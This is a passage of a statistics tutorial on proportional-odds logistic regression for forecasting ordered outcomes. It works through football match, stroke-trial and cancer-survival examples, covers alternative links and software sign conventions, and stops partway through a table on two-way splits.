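# Proportional-odds logistic regression for forecasting ordered outcomes

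## Ordered outcomes and what a forecast of them contains

Proportional-odds logistic regression is a statistical model for outcomes that fall into one of several ordered categories, such as a loss, a draw or a win. It uses one or more predictors, which are facts available before the outcome, to calculate a probability for each category. It is also called ordered logit or ordinal logistic regression. Researchers in economics, medicine and the social sciences use it alongside a closely related model, the ordered probit. Greene (2013), in *Models for Ordered Choices*, lists more than thirty subjects studied with the ordered probit, including bond ratings, monetary policy, injuries in car crashes and pet ownership. Much of that work explains past outcomes, but the same equations also produce forecasts, because anyone who knows the predictors for a new case can compute its probabilities in advance.

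### Ordinal, nominal and measured outcomes

An ordinal outcome has categories with a natural order but no agreed distances between them. In credit ratings, for example, an AA bond is safer than an A bond, and an A bond is safer than a BBB bond, but the two steps may not be the same size. Other examples are a central bank's decision to cut, hold or raise its interest rate, and a patient's condition after a stroke, rated on a scale from death to good recovery.

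The categories of a nominal outcome have no order, or the analyst treats them as unordered. *Analysis of Ordinal Categorical Data* (Agresti, 2010) gives marital status and favourite type of music as examples. A measured outcome is a number in fixed units, such as tomorrow's temperature, where the gap between 10 and 15 degrees equals the gap between 15 and 20.

Some outcomes fall between ordered categories and measurements. Weather observers report cloud cover, the subject of *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction* (2020), in eighths of the sky, which resembles a measurement. But by convention they reserve 0 for a completely clear sky and 8 for a completely covered one, so a single wisp of cloud makes a 1 and a single gap makes a 7. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 7 to 8 can therefore represent almost no difference in cloud.

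The order of the outcomes can also be doubtful. Greene gives the example of the number of cars a household owns. The counts have an obvious order, but they are not necessarily an ordered measure of what the household wants, since two small cars and one large one may serve different purposes. Several transport researchers have preferred a nominal model for that reason.

A football match is a simpler case. The results can be numbered 1 for an away win, 2 for a draw and 3 for a home win, so higher categories are better for the home team. This order follows the goal difference, which is zero for a draw. A forecaster might predict the result from one number, the home team's Elo rating minus the away team's. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, rise after a win and fall after a defeat, and change more when the result is surprising.

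### A probability for every category

A probabilistic forecast of an ordinal outcome gives one probability to each category, and the probabilities sum to one. Because the categories are ordered, it also makes sense to add the probabilities from the lowest category up. The cumulative probability of category k, P(Y ≤ k), is the probability that the outcome falls in category k or below. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities recovers the category probabilities, so the two sets of numbers hold the same information.

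Agresti (2013), in *Modeling Ordinal Categorical Data*, works through a drug trial with 802 patients who had suffered a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that is one kind of stroke. The patients received a placebo or one of three doses, and doctors recorded one of five outcomes. A proportional-odds model gave these probabilities for the placebo and the highest dose:

| Outcome | Placebo | Placebo, cumulative | High dose | High dose, cumulative |
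|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Vegetative state | 0.089 | 0.379 | 0.070 | 0.265 |
| Major disability | 0.247 | 0.626 | 0.233 | 0.497 |
| Minor disability | 0.242 | 0.868 | 0.298 | 0.795 |
| Good recovery | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 1.000 |

The chance of major disability or worse is 0.63 on placebo and 0.50 on the high dose. A forecaster who reported only the most likely category would forecast death for the first group and minor disability for the second, even though no category's probability differs between the groups by as much as 0.10. The median category, the first at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, is little better. It moves from major to minor disability because the high-dose chance of major disability or worse, 0.497 before rounding, is just below 0.5. Agresti criticises the median in his textbook because a tiny shift of probability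 can move it to the next category.

### Odds, logits and logistic regression

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 1.5 = 0.41. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z back into a probability, so z = 0.41 gives 0.6 again. A probability of one half has a logit of zero, and 0.4 has a logit of −0.41.

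The point of the conversion is that a logit can be any number, while a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. A regression model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results, and this sum, the linear predictor, has no natural limits. As Agresti (1989), in *Tutorial on Modeling Ordered Categorical Response Data*, explains, a straight line for the probability itself would run above 1 or below 0 at extreme values of the predictor. Binary logistic regression, the standard model for an outcome with two categories, puts the straight line on the logit instead:

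logit P(home win) = α + βx

Let x be the home team's rating lead in hundreds of Elo points, with α = −0.3 and β = 0.6 as values invented for illustration. When the ratings are equal, the logit is −0.3 and the chance of a home win is 0.43. A lead of 100 points raises the logit to 0.3 and the chance to 0.57. Going from 400 points to 500 also adds 0.6 to the logit, but raises the chance only from 0.89 to 0.94. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by e^0.6 = 1.82, which changes the probability most when the match is close to even.

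For more than two categories without an order, the usual choice is the multinomial logit. It takes one category as a reference and gives every other category its own intercept a_k and its own slope b_k for each predictor. With one predictor,

P(Y = k) = exp(a_k + b_k x) / Σ_h exp(a_h + b_h x)

where the sum runs over all categories and the reference category has a = b = 0. An equivalent form is ln[P(Y = k)/P(Y = reference)] = a_k + b_k x, so each equation compares one category with the reference. With two categories the formula reduces to binary logistic regression. Nothing in it depends on the order of the labels: an analyst who numbered the draw 3 and the home win 2 would get the same forecast.

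The multinomial logit is more general than the proportional-odds model, so it needs more parameters. For an outcome with five categories and ten predictors, the multinomial logit has four intercepts and forty slopes, while the proportional-odds model has four cutpoints, which serve as intercepts, and ten slopes.

### Overfitting and out-of-sample testing

Extra parameters let a model fit its data more closely, including patterns that arose by chance and will not recur. This overfitting makes the model perform better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. The remedy is out-of-sample testing, which means fitting the model on some cases and judging its forecasts of others. For football, the natural split is to fit on past seasons and forecast the next. A simple model can do better than a more flexible one even when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Agresti makes this point about the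 proportional-odds model, whose estimates may be biased and still have a smaller average squared error than those of a more flexible model.

Williams and Quiroz (2019) give a space shuttle example in *Ordinal Regression Models*. The outcome is the number of times hot gas damaged the booster rockets' joint seals on a flight, in three categories: none, one or two, and three or more. They fitted a proportional-odds model to 23 flights before the Challenger disaster of January 1986, with launch date and temperature as predictors. Their forecast for Challenger gave a 99.96% probability of three or more incidents.

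The forecast is out of sample but is weak evidence for the model. Challenger launched at 31°F and the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F, so the near-certainty depends on the logistic curve remaining accurate 22 degrees below anything in the data. Nobody can score the forecast either, because the data include no damage count for Challenger.

### What a straight line through the categories loses

A common shortcut is to number the categories 1, 2, 3 and fit an ordinary linear regression to the numbers. Jones and Westerland (2006), in *Order Matters (?)*, informally searched social science research from 1995 to 2005 and found 57 papers with ordinal outcomes, 23 of which used linear regression.

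For a forecaster, the most obvious fault of linear regression on numbered categories is that it predicts an average and gives no probabilities. If an away win, draw and home win are scored 1, 2 and 3, a prediction of 2.0 is consistent with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, but also with 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which make a draw twice as likely. The scores are also arbitrary. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put a draw halfway between defeat and victory, while the 0, 1 and 3 points awarded in a league table put it nearer to defeat. Agresti notes that changing 1, 2, 3 to 0, 5, 10 does not affect the conclusions, but that unequal spacing such as 1, 2, 5 may. Linear regression can also predict values above the top category or below the bottom one. It assumes that outcomes have a constant spread around the fitted line, but the spread shrinks where nearly every case falls in the same end category.

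These faults can produce effects that do not exist. Agresti simulated 100 cases in which a hidden continuous quantity had mean 20 + 0.6x − 40z and standard deviation 10, where x ran from 0 to 100 and z was either 0 or 1. The effect of x was the same in both groups. Agresti then cut the hidden quantity at 20, 40, 60 and 80 to make five categories and fitted straight lines to the category numbers. The slope for z = 0 was about twice as steep as the slope for z = 1. In the z = 1 group, most cases with x below 50 were already in the lowest category, so a further fall in the hidden quantity could not lower their category. Standard ordinal models fitted the same data well with the same effect of x in both groups.

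Linear regression does not, on its own, give a forecaster a probability for each of three match results. Agresti still accepts it as a way to spot predictors with a clear effect, and Williams and Quiroz allow that it may be adequate when an outcome has several categories.

### What ignoring the order loses

The opposite error is to treat ordered categories as nominal. Agresti constructed a table of 88 cases, with four ordered rows and four ordered columns, in which the counts are highest along the diagonal and fall away on either side. The usual chi-squared test, which ignores order, gives a P-value of 0.30, far from evidence of any relationship. Tests that use the order give about 0.002 or 0.001. The chi-squared test divides its power among nine independent ways in which rows and columns might be related, while the ordinal tests concentrate theirs on one, a steady trend.

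Agresti designed that table to make the contrast large, but real data can also be summarized with fewer parameters. In Agresti's tutorial, the outcome is mental health in four categories, from well to impaired, for people whose parents came from six levels of socioeconomic status. Comparing neighbouring levels at each of the three ways of splitting the outcome in two gives 15 odds ratios, from 0.92 to 1.47. A proportional-odds model replaces all 15 with one estimate, 1.18, which means that the odds of being in a healthier category rather than a worse one rise by 18% for each step up in the parents' status. The model fits the table very well.

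The advantage holds only if there is a trend. A test for a trend could miss the effect of a predictor that made draws more likely and both home and away wins less likely, because that effect has no single direction. Both examples also concern detecting a relationship, and a model can be good for detecting relationships without forecasting better than other models.

### Origins of the model

The model grew out of research on insects, poisons and disease. Greene and Hensher (2009), in *Modeling Ordered Choices*, trace it to Aitchison and Silvey, who in 1957 modelled the stages of an insect's life, and to Snell, who in 1964 fitted logistic curves to ranked scores such as excellent, good and poor. All three worked with proportions in groups. In 1967 Walker and Duncan published a method for individual records that could handle many predictors at once, and applied its two-category form to a ten-year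 study of coronary disease.

Walker and Duncan's three-category form separated heart attack, angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and no coronary disease. It used the same slopes for the probability of a heart attack as for the probability of a heart attack or angina. According to Greene and Hensher, Walker and Duncan expected the slopes to be at least roughly equal if the two conditions are grades of one disease, but doubted that they would be if the conditions are distinct diseases.

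The political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina introduced the ordered probit in its modern form in 1975, using Congressional voting on the 1965 Medicare Bill as their example. They treated the recorded category as a coarse measurement of a hidden continuous quantity, and used the normal distribution where the ordered logit uses the logistic.

McCullagh (1980) then set out a general class of regression models for ordinal data that use the order of the categories without assigning them scores. According to Jones and Westerland, McCullagh gave the logit version the name "proportional odds". One of McCullagh's applications, which Greene and Hensher reproduce, uses data on the tonsil size of 1,398 children, 72 of whom carried the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*. Among carriers, 19 had tonsils of normal size, 29 had enlarged tonsils and 24 had greatly enlarged ones. Among the other children,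 the counts were 497, 560 and 269.

In these counts, the odds of normal rather than enlarged or greatly enlarged tonsils were 0.60 times as high for carriers as for non-carriers. The odds of normal or enlarged rather than greatly enlarged tonsils were 0.51 times as high. The proportional-odds model replaces these two ratios with one, on the assumption that the difference between 0.60 and 0.51 is due to chance.

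## From a predictor to a probability for each category

A forecaster can split three ordered match results in two at two places: an away win against anything better for the home team, or an away win or draw against a home win. The proportional-odds model uses a binary logistic regression for each split and gives all the splits the same slope. For an outcome Y with categories numbered 1 to K and one predictor x, the model is

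logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − βx, for k = 1, …, K − 1

The cutpoints θ_k increase with k. The top category needs no equation of its own because P(Y ≤ K) is always 1. With several predictors, βx becomes β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + …. Agresti (1999) explains that the minus sign before βx gives the slopes their usual interpretation. A positive β means that a larger x lowers the probability of category k or below, and so moves probability towards the higher categories.

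### A worked football forecast

As before, the results run from 1 for an away win to 3 for a home win, and x is the home team's rating lead in hundreds of Elo points. The values θ_1 = −0.9, θ_2 = 0.3 and β = 0.6 are invented for illustration. In practice, a forecaster estimates these parameters from past matches.

Suppose the home team leads by 200 points, so x = 2. The linear predictor is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting it from the cutpoints gives logits of −0.9 − 1.2 = −2.1 and 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9. The logistic function then turns these into cumulative probabilities:

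P(Y ≤ 1) = 1/(1 + e^2.1) = 0.109

P(Y ≤ 2) = 1/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.289

The chance of an away win is the first cumulative probability, 0.109. The chance of a draw is the second minus the first, 0.289 − 0.109 = 0.180. The chance of a home win is the remainder, 1 − 0.289 = 0.711.

When the ratings are equal, x = 0 and the logits are the cutpoints. The cumulative probabilities are 0.289 and 0.574, so the forecast is 0.289 for an away win, 0.285 for a draw and 0.426 for a home win.

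The same steps work for any number of categories. Writing F for the logistic function, the general formula is

P(Y = k) = F(θ_k − βx) − F(θ_{k−1} − βx)

where F(θ_0 − βx) counts as 0 and F(θ_K − βx) counts as 1. Because the cutpoints increase, the subtraction can never give a negative probability.

In the example, the home team is the favourite even when the ratings are equal, because the cutpoints contain the home advantage. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) applies the same formula to English Premier League matches, but adds a fixed bonus to the home team's rating before taking the difference. It uses Glicko-2 ratings, a development of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The two ways of handling home advantage are equivalent when the bonus is the same for every match. For example,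 cutpoints of −0.9 and 0.3 give the same forecasts as cutpoints of −0.6 and 0.6 with 50 Elo points added to the home team's rating.

With more predictors, only the first step gets longer. In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) fits the model to Swedish patients with cancer of the cardia, where the gullet meets the stomach. The outcome is survival after diagnosis in three categories: one year, two to four years, and five years or more. The estimated cutpoints are 3.327 and 4.926. The slopes are 1.400 for treatment at a hospital that sees many such patients, 0.008 for each year of age, 0.639 for living in a rural area and 1.123 for being male.

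For a 70-year-old man from a rural area who was treated at a high-volume hospital, these estimates give a linear predictor of 3.72 and probabilities of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. For the same man at a low-volume hospital, the linear predictor is 2.32 and the probabilities are 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07. The difference is large, but these are forecasts and do not establish that the hospital caused the difference. Ding, following an argument by the statistician Donald Rubin, has more trust in a comparison by hospital of diagnosis, because where patients are diagnosed is closer to random than where they are treated. In that comparison, the slope for a high-volume hospital is only 0.22, with a standard error of 0.36.

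### Why the odds are proportional

Going from equal ratings to a 200-point lead changes the odds as follows:

| Event | Odds at x = 0 | Odds at x = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.74 | 2.46 | 3.32 |
| Draw or home win (avoiding defeat) | 2.46 | 8.17 | 3.32 |

Both odds rise by the same factor, e^1.2 = 3.32, which is why the model is called proportional-odds. The odds of finishing above category k are e^(βx − θ_k), so raising x by 2 multiplies them by e^(2β), whatever the cutpoint θ_k. The factor of 1.82 for each extra 100 points, from the binary model of a home win, therefore also applies to avoiding defeat.

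The rule applies to odds but not to probabilities. The chance of a home win rises from 0.426 to 0.711, a factor of 1.67, while the chance of avoiding defeat rises from 0.711 to 0.891, a factor of 1.25. The rule also applies only to events that include every outcome on one side of a cutpoint. A draw lies between two cutpoints, so its odds have no fixed multiplier. They fall from 0.40 to 0.22 in this example but would rise over other ranges of x.

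A graph of the two cumulative probabilities against x also shows this property. The curves have the same S shape and are separated horizontally by (θ_2 − θ_1)/β, which is 2 in the example, or 200 Elo points. This is why 0.289 appears twice in the worked forecast, as the chance of an away win when the ratings are equal and as the chance of an away win or draw when the home team leads by 200 points.

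### An unobserved quantity behind the categories

The same formula follows from a simple account of how ordered categories might arise. Suppose that each match has an unobserved continuous quantity Y*, which might represent how much better the home team performs on the day:

Y* = βx + ε

Here ε is random noise that does not depend on x and follows the standard logistic distribution, so that P(ε ≤ z) = F(z). This distribution has a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve and a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. The cutpoints divide the scale of Y* into three intervals. The away team wins if Y* is at or below θ_1, the match is drawn if Y* falls between θ_1 and θ_2, and the home team wins if Y* is above θ_2. Then

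P(Y ≤ k) = P(βx + ε ≤ θ_k) = P(ε ≤ θ_k − βx) = F(θ_k − βx)

Taking the logit of both sides gives the proportional-odds model, including its minus sign. A lead of 100 Elo points moves the centre of the distribution by 0.6, which is one third of a standard deviation of the noise, so luck on the day affects the result more than any ordinary difference in rating.

For some outcomes, the continuous quantity clearly exists. Income brackets, for example, divide an amount of money at known points. For others, such as a scale from death to good recovery, its existence is debatable. A forecaster does not have to decide whether it exists, because the formula gives valid probabilities for any increasing set of cutpoints.

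Christensen (2016) shows in *Analysis of ordinal data with cumulative link models* that the observed categories cannot determine the origin or units of the hidden scale. Suppose Y* has intercept a, slope β* and cutpoints θ_k* on the hidden scale, and its noise is s times the standard amount. The observable cutpoints are then (θ_k* − a)/s, and the observable slope is β*/s. Multiplying the hidden intercept, slope, cutpoints and noise by ten therefore leaves every forecast unchanged.

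A slope measures a predictor's effect relative to the noise, so it can change when another predictor enters the model. Christensen illustrates this with an experiment in which nine judges rated the bitterness of wine from 1 to 5. The winemakers had varied the temperature and whether the juice stayed in contact with the grape skins. In an ordered probit, the slope for a warm temperature was 1.37 on its own and 1.50 once the model included skin contact. In a linear regression on the scores, it was 1.17 both times because the experiment was balanced. A larger slope in a model with more predictors therefore does not show that the earlier model had the effect wrong.

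As *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* points out, the intercepts can reproduce any distribution of the outcome for a reference group, so the logistic noise doesn't force the categories into a particular pattern at a given x. If evenly rated teams produced 10% away wins, 60% draws and 30% home wins, cutpoints of −2.20 and 0.85 would match those figures exactly. The model does make an assumption about how the distribution changes as x moves away from the reference group's value. Whether or not a hidden quantity exists, the forecasts can be good if this assumption is nearly right and will be wrong if it is wrong.

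### How each category responds to the predictor

The example's forecasts over a range of rating leads are as follows (some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

| Home team's rating lead | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | 0.711 | 0.180 | 0.109 |
| −200 | 0.574 | 0.243 | 0.182 |
| −100 | 0.426 | 0.285 | 0.289 |
| −50 | 0.354 | 0.291 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.426 |
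| 100 | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.574 |
| 200 | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.711 |
| 400 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.891 |

The chances of the two end categories change steadily down the table, with a home win becoming more likely and an away win less likely. The chance of a draw rises to a single peak and then falls, even though β is positive.

A little calculus gives a simple rule for the direction of any category. For a small increase in x, the probability of category k changes at the rate

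β × P(Y = k) × [P(Y < k) − P(Y > k)]

When β is positive, increasing the predictor raises a category's probability if more probability lies below that category than above it, and lowers it if more lies above. Because no probability lies below the bottom category or above the top one, the bottom category can only lose probability and the top category can only gain it. For a middle category, the sign of β alone does not determine whether the probability rises or falls.

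The stroke trial described earlier is an example. Agresti estimated a single positive slope for dose, meaning better outcomes at higher doses. At the highest dose, the fitted chance of minor disability was higher than on placebo, and the fitted chance of major disability was slightly lower. From the slope alone, a reader could tell that death would become less likely and good recovery more likely, but not whether either kind of disability would become more or less likely.

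### The cap on middle categories

A middle category is most likely when the categories below it and the categories above it have equal total probability. The logistic curve is symmetric, so this happens when βx is halfway between the category's two cutpoints. In the football example, the halfway point is −0.3, which gives x = −0.5. A draw is therefore most likely when the away team is rated 50 points higher, which is enough to cancel the home advantage.

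At the peak, each cutpoint is half the gap away from βx. If d is the gap between the cutpoints, the height of the peak is

F(d/2) − F(−d/2) = tanh(d/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as d increases. The gap in the example is 1.2, so the highest possible chance of a draw is tanh(0.3) = 0.291. No rating difference can make a draw likelier than that. Adding more predictors to the linear predictor would not lift the limit while the cutpoints stayed the same, because every predictor acts by moving βx along the same curve. A forecaster who knew that two cautious teams were about to play for a point that suited both could not express it through the linear predictor. Later models free the middle category by letting slopes or spread vary.

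The cap also affects which result a forecaster would name as the most likely. Among three categories, the middle one can be the most likely only if its peak probability is above one third, which requires a gap of more than 1.39 between its cutpoints. A peak of one half requires a gap of 2.20. With a gap of 1.2, a draw is never the most likely result. Draws may really be that hard to foresee, so the absence of predicted draws does not show that the probabilities are wrong.

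### Stochastic ordering

Raising βx lowers the cumulative probability at every cutpoint. If two matches have different linear predictors, the home team in the match with the higher one therefore has a higher chance of winning and a higher chance of avoiding defeat. Two distributions are stochastically ordered when one has cumulative probabilities at least as high as the other's at every point, so any two forecasts from the proportional-odds model are stochastically ordered.

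This rules out some patterns a forecaster might want. Suppose one match is between two attacking teams and another is between two defensive teams, with equal ratings in both. A home win and an away win might both be more likely in the first match than in the second. The model cannot represent that difference, because it would need to lower one cumulative probability and raise the other. Agresti describes such models as designed to detect shifts in location, not changes in spread.

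Agresti gives an example from the 2006 General Social Survey in the United States, with 4,334 respondents grouped by region and by whether their religious beliefs were fundamentalist, moderate or liberal. The Northeast had a smaller share of fundamentalists than the West, but also a slightly smaller share of liberals. The model's fitted probabilities follow from Agresti's estimates:

| Region | | Fundamentalist | Moderate | Liberal |
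|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Observed | 0.136 | 0.519 | 0.345 |
| Northeast | Fitted | 0.209 | 0.391 | 0.401 |
| West | Observed | 0.198 | 0.436 | 0.366 |
| West | Fitted | 0.221 | 0.395 | 0.384 |

The model had to place the Northeast either above or below the West, so its predicted probabilities for the two regions are almost the same. The estimated cutpoints are also only 1.73 apart, which caps the predicted share of moderates at 0.41 in any region, but more than half of the respondents in the Northeast were moderates. With 678 respondents there, chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 13 percentage points. A forecaster who used this model for another Northeasterner would understate the probability of the most common answer.

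### Merging and reversing categories

If the model holds for a set of categories, it also holds with the same β after an analyst merges neighbouring ones. Merging removes a cutpoint and leaves the other equations as they were. Suppose that a forecaster merges away wins and draws into "no home win". Only the equation for θ_2 remains, and it gives

logit P(home win) = −0.3 + 0.6x

This is the binary logistic regression for a home win used earlier. Merging draws and home wins instead gives logit P(avoiding defeat) = 0.9 + 0.6x, with the same slope. The result holds only when the merged categories are neighbours. Merging home and away wins into "not a draw" does not give a logistic regression in x, because the chance of a draw rises and then falls as x increases.

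Estimates from real data will differ somewhat after merging categories, because the merged data contain less information. Christensen fitted a binary logistic regression at each of the four splits of the wine ratings, with skin contact as the only predictor. With the signs reversed to match the ordinal model, the estimates were 1.48, 1.10, 1.37 and 1.01, with standard errors from 0.51 to 1.14. The proportional-odds model gave 1.21, which is close to the average of the four, and its standard error of 0.45 was smaller than any of theirs.

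The property is useful when studies record the same outcome in different numbers of categories. Christensen notes that the studies' slopes remain comparable as long as the amount of noise is similar. The multinomial logit lacks this property. If two categories have different slopes, the log of their combined probability relative to the reference category is not linear in x, so the merged outcome no longer follows a multinomial logit.

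Reversing the scale also leaves a proportional-odds model's probability for each outcome unchanged. If a home win becomes category 1 and an away win category 3, the slope changes from 0.6 to −0.6, and the cutpoints change sign and swap places, becoming −0.3 and 0.9.

### Other links

The logit is one choice of link, the function that connects a cumulative probability to θ_k − βx. Other links give other members of the family that Christensen calls cumulative link models, and each link corresponds to a different distribution for the noise in the hidden quantity. All of these models have one slope per predictor, produce stochastically ordered forecasts, and limit how much probability a middle category can receive. Only the logit version has a constant odds ratio, so the name "proportional odds" applies to it alone.

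The probit link corresponds to normal noise. Its standard deviation is 1 instead of 1.81, so its slopes and cutpoints are smaller. Agresti finds that logit estimates tend to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit estimates. Dividing the football values by 1.6 gives these forecasts:

| Rating lead | Link | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logit | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.426 |
| 0 | Probit | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.426 |
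| 200 | Logit | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.711 |
| 200 | Probit | 0.095 | 0.192 | 0.713 |

The difference would be hard to detect in ordinary matches. It grows in the tails, where the logistic distribution puts more probability than the normal does. At a lead of 500 points, the logit version gives the away team a 2.0% chance of winning and the probit version gives it 0.7%. A forecaster who often deals with such mismatches has more reason to compare the two.

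Even a very large sample may not show clearly whether the logit or probit link fits better. To illustrate this difficulty, Agresti fitted both links to data on education and religious beliefs from 49,040 people. The deviance, a measure of misfit for which lower is better, was 45.4 for the logit and 48.7 for the probit. Treating each level of education as a separate group, instead of assuming a straight-line trend, lowered the deviances to 2.4 and 5.2, so the fit depended far more on how education entered the model than on the choice of link.

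The complementary log-log link makes a larger change:

log(−log[1 − P(Y ≤ k)]) = θ_k − βx

The complementary log-log link has an asymmetric curve. The cumulative probability approaches 1 faster than it approaches 0, and the probability of a middle category does not peak halfway between its cutpoints. The link suits outcomes that record how long something lasted, in ordered intervals. Each extra unit of x raises the probability of lasting beyond category k to the power e^(−β), for every k. This is called the proportional hazards property in survival analysis.

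Agresti applies the complementary log-log link to US life tables for men and women, black and white, with length of life in five intervals. The estimates imply that the proportion of men who live beyond a given age equals the proportion of women raised to the power 1.71. Among white women, 87.9% lived beyond 65, so the predicted proportion for white men is 0.879^1.71, or 0.80. The actual proportion was 0.805. Logit and probit versions also fitted these data well, so the main advantage of the complementary log-log link here is its interpretation.

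The direction of the scale matters with the complementary log-log link because, as Christensen explains, using it on reversed categories is the same as using the log-log link on the original order. Christensen compared the links on incomes in the northeastern United States in 1960 and 1970, which McCullagh had analysed in seven brackets. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data, was −352.9 for the complementary log-log link, −353.4 for the logit and −355.6 for the log-log link, where higher is better. An analyst who listed the brackets from richest to poorest and kept the complementary log-log link would therefore have got the fit with a log-likelihood of −355.6 instead of −352.9. The data are percentages from samples of unknown size, so these figures can be used to rank the links but not to judge whether the differences could be due to chance.

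### Sign conventions in software

Statistical packages write the proportional-odds model in at least three ways. They all give the same forecasts, but they print different numbers for the same fitted model. For the football example they would be:

| Form of the model | Software | Slope | Intercepts or cutpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − βx | polr and clm in R, ologit in Stata, SPSS | 0.6 | −0.9, 0.3 |
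| logit P(Y ≤ k) = α_k + βx | vglm with the cumulative family in R, PROC LOGISTIC in SAS | −0.6 | −0.9, 0.3 |
| logit P(Y ≥ k) = α_k + βx, for k = 2, 3 | lrm and propodds in R | 0.6 | 0.9, −0.3 |

Agresti analyzed the stroke trial with four of these programs. The slope for dose was −0.175 in vglm and SAS and +0.175 in polr and Stata. All four programs gave the same four intercepts, starting at −0.719, so a reader can't tell from the intercepts that the slope's sign differs. The fitted probabilities from the two R functions, vglm and polr, agreed to at least four decimal places.

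The third form models the probability of being in a given category or a higher one. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* uses it for pain in four levels, numbered 0 for none to 3 for severe. The intercepts are 1, 0 and −1, and the slopes are −0.5 for men and −0.4 for active treatment. For a man on active treatment, the logits of "at least mild", "at least moderate" and "severe" pain are 0.1, −0.9 and −1.9, and the probabilities are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.13. The probability of moderate pain is therefore 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16. Changing the signs of the intercepts and keeping the slopes unchanged converts the model to the θ_k − βx form, with cutpoints of −1, 0 and 1.

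Mixing the two sign conventions can reverse a forecast. Suppose someone copies the estimates −0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 from polr into a spreadsheet that calculates θ_k + βx. For a home team with a 200-point lead, the spreadsheet gives 0.574 for an away win, 0.243 for a draw and 0.182 for a home win. The correct probabilities are 0.109, 0.180 and 0.711. The wrong forecast is the one for a home team that trails by 200 points. It looks plausible because its probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the mistake has no effect when the ratings are equal.

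Other mixtures are easier to catch. If the lrm estimates 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 are used as though they gave P(Y ≤ k), the cumulative probabilities for the same match are 0.891 and 0.711. These should rise with k but instead fall, so the draw gets a probability of −0.180.

The test case should be a lopsided match, because a match with equal ratings would not reveal the first mistake. The forecaster can calculate the probabilities for that match by hand and compare them with the package's predictions. In the football example, a strong home favourite should have a high chance of a home win.

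## Preparing the categories and fitting the model

A forecaster has to estimate θ_1, θ_2 and β from past cases. The first step is to choose the outcome categories, because they affect how precisely the forecaster can estimate the slopes.

### Deciding whether the order is real

Categories can have an order for one question and none for another. For example, patients leaving hospital may go home, to a rehabilitation centre or to a nursing home. These destinations have at least a rough order if the question is how much care the patients need, but none if it is where beds will be in demand. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* treats agreement among clinicians about which outcomes are worse than others as the most important assumption of an ordinal analysis. The same requirement makes sense outside medicine, where the people who will use a forecast should be able to agree on the order before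 they see any data.

Some outcome scales have an order that few people would dispute. *artcat* (White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for planning trials, describes an influenza trial with six outcomes, from worst to best: death, intensive care, hospital with extra oxygen, hospital without it, discharge without a return to normal activities, and full recovery.

An outcome such as "cancelled" has no correct position between an away win and a home win, because a cancelled football match is neither better nor worse for the home team than a draw. One solution is to use a binary logistic regression to forecast whether the match takes place and a proportional-odds model to forecast the result if it does. Suppose the chance of cancellation is 2% and the home team leads by 200 Elo points. Multiplying the earlier probabilities by 0.98 gives 0.107 for an away win, 0.176 for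 a draw and 0.697 for a home win, leaving 0.020 for cancellation.

Other interruptions belong at one end of the scale. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* gives the example of creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A patient who needs dialysis is worse off than any patient with only a creatinine reading, so the analyst can replace that patient's reading with any number above the highest one observed. The exact number doesn't matter because the model uses only the order of the values.

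### Rare categories

A rare category adds one cutpoint and no slopes to the proportional-odds model, so there is usually little reason to merge it with a neighbour. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, analyses 148 patients whose outcome has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Only six patients were at level 0 and five at level 5. Harrell kept all seven levels in the proportional-odds model and merged the rare ones only to fit more flexible models, which need enough cases in each category. The estimated probability of a rare category will still be imprecise. Five cases out of 148 is 3.4%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

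Merging categories is also a poor way to fix unequal slopes. *When proportional odds is a poor assumption* describes a simulation with 200 cases in two groups and eight categories, in which the probabilities for the two groups had no systematic relationship. The proportional-odds model fitted some categories badly, and four ways of merging them helped little. This was a visual comparison on one simulated data set, so it shows only that merging can fail. A forecaster who tries several mergers and keeps the one that fits best also risks overfitting.

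If users need only a few broad categories, the forecaster can fit the model to finer ones and add up their probabilities afterwards. A model fitted to merged categories cannot provide probabilities for the finer ones.

### What a two-way split loses

The most drastic merger leaves two categories. With Harrell's 148 patients, it is possible to measure what this costs. The predictors were treatment (A or B) and a measure of disease severity at the start. The full model estimated a treatment slope of −1.13, with a standard error of 0.33. Harrell then fitted a binary logistic regression at each of the six possible splits and divided the variance of the full model's treatment estimate by the variance of the binary one. This ratio is the efficiency of the split:

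| Split | Patients at or above the split | Efficiency | Sample needed to match the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 142 | 0.13 | 7.6 times as large |
| 2 or higher | 123 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 or higher | 84 | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
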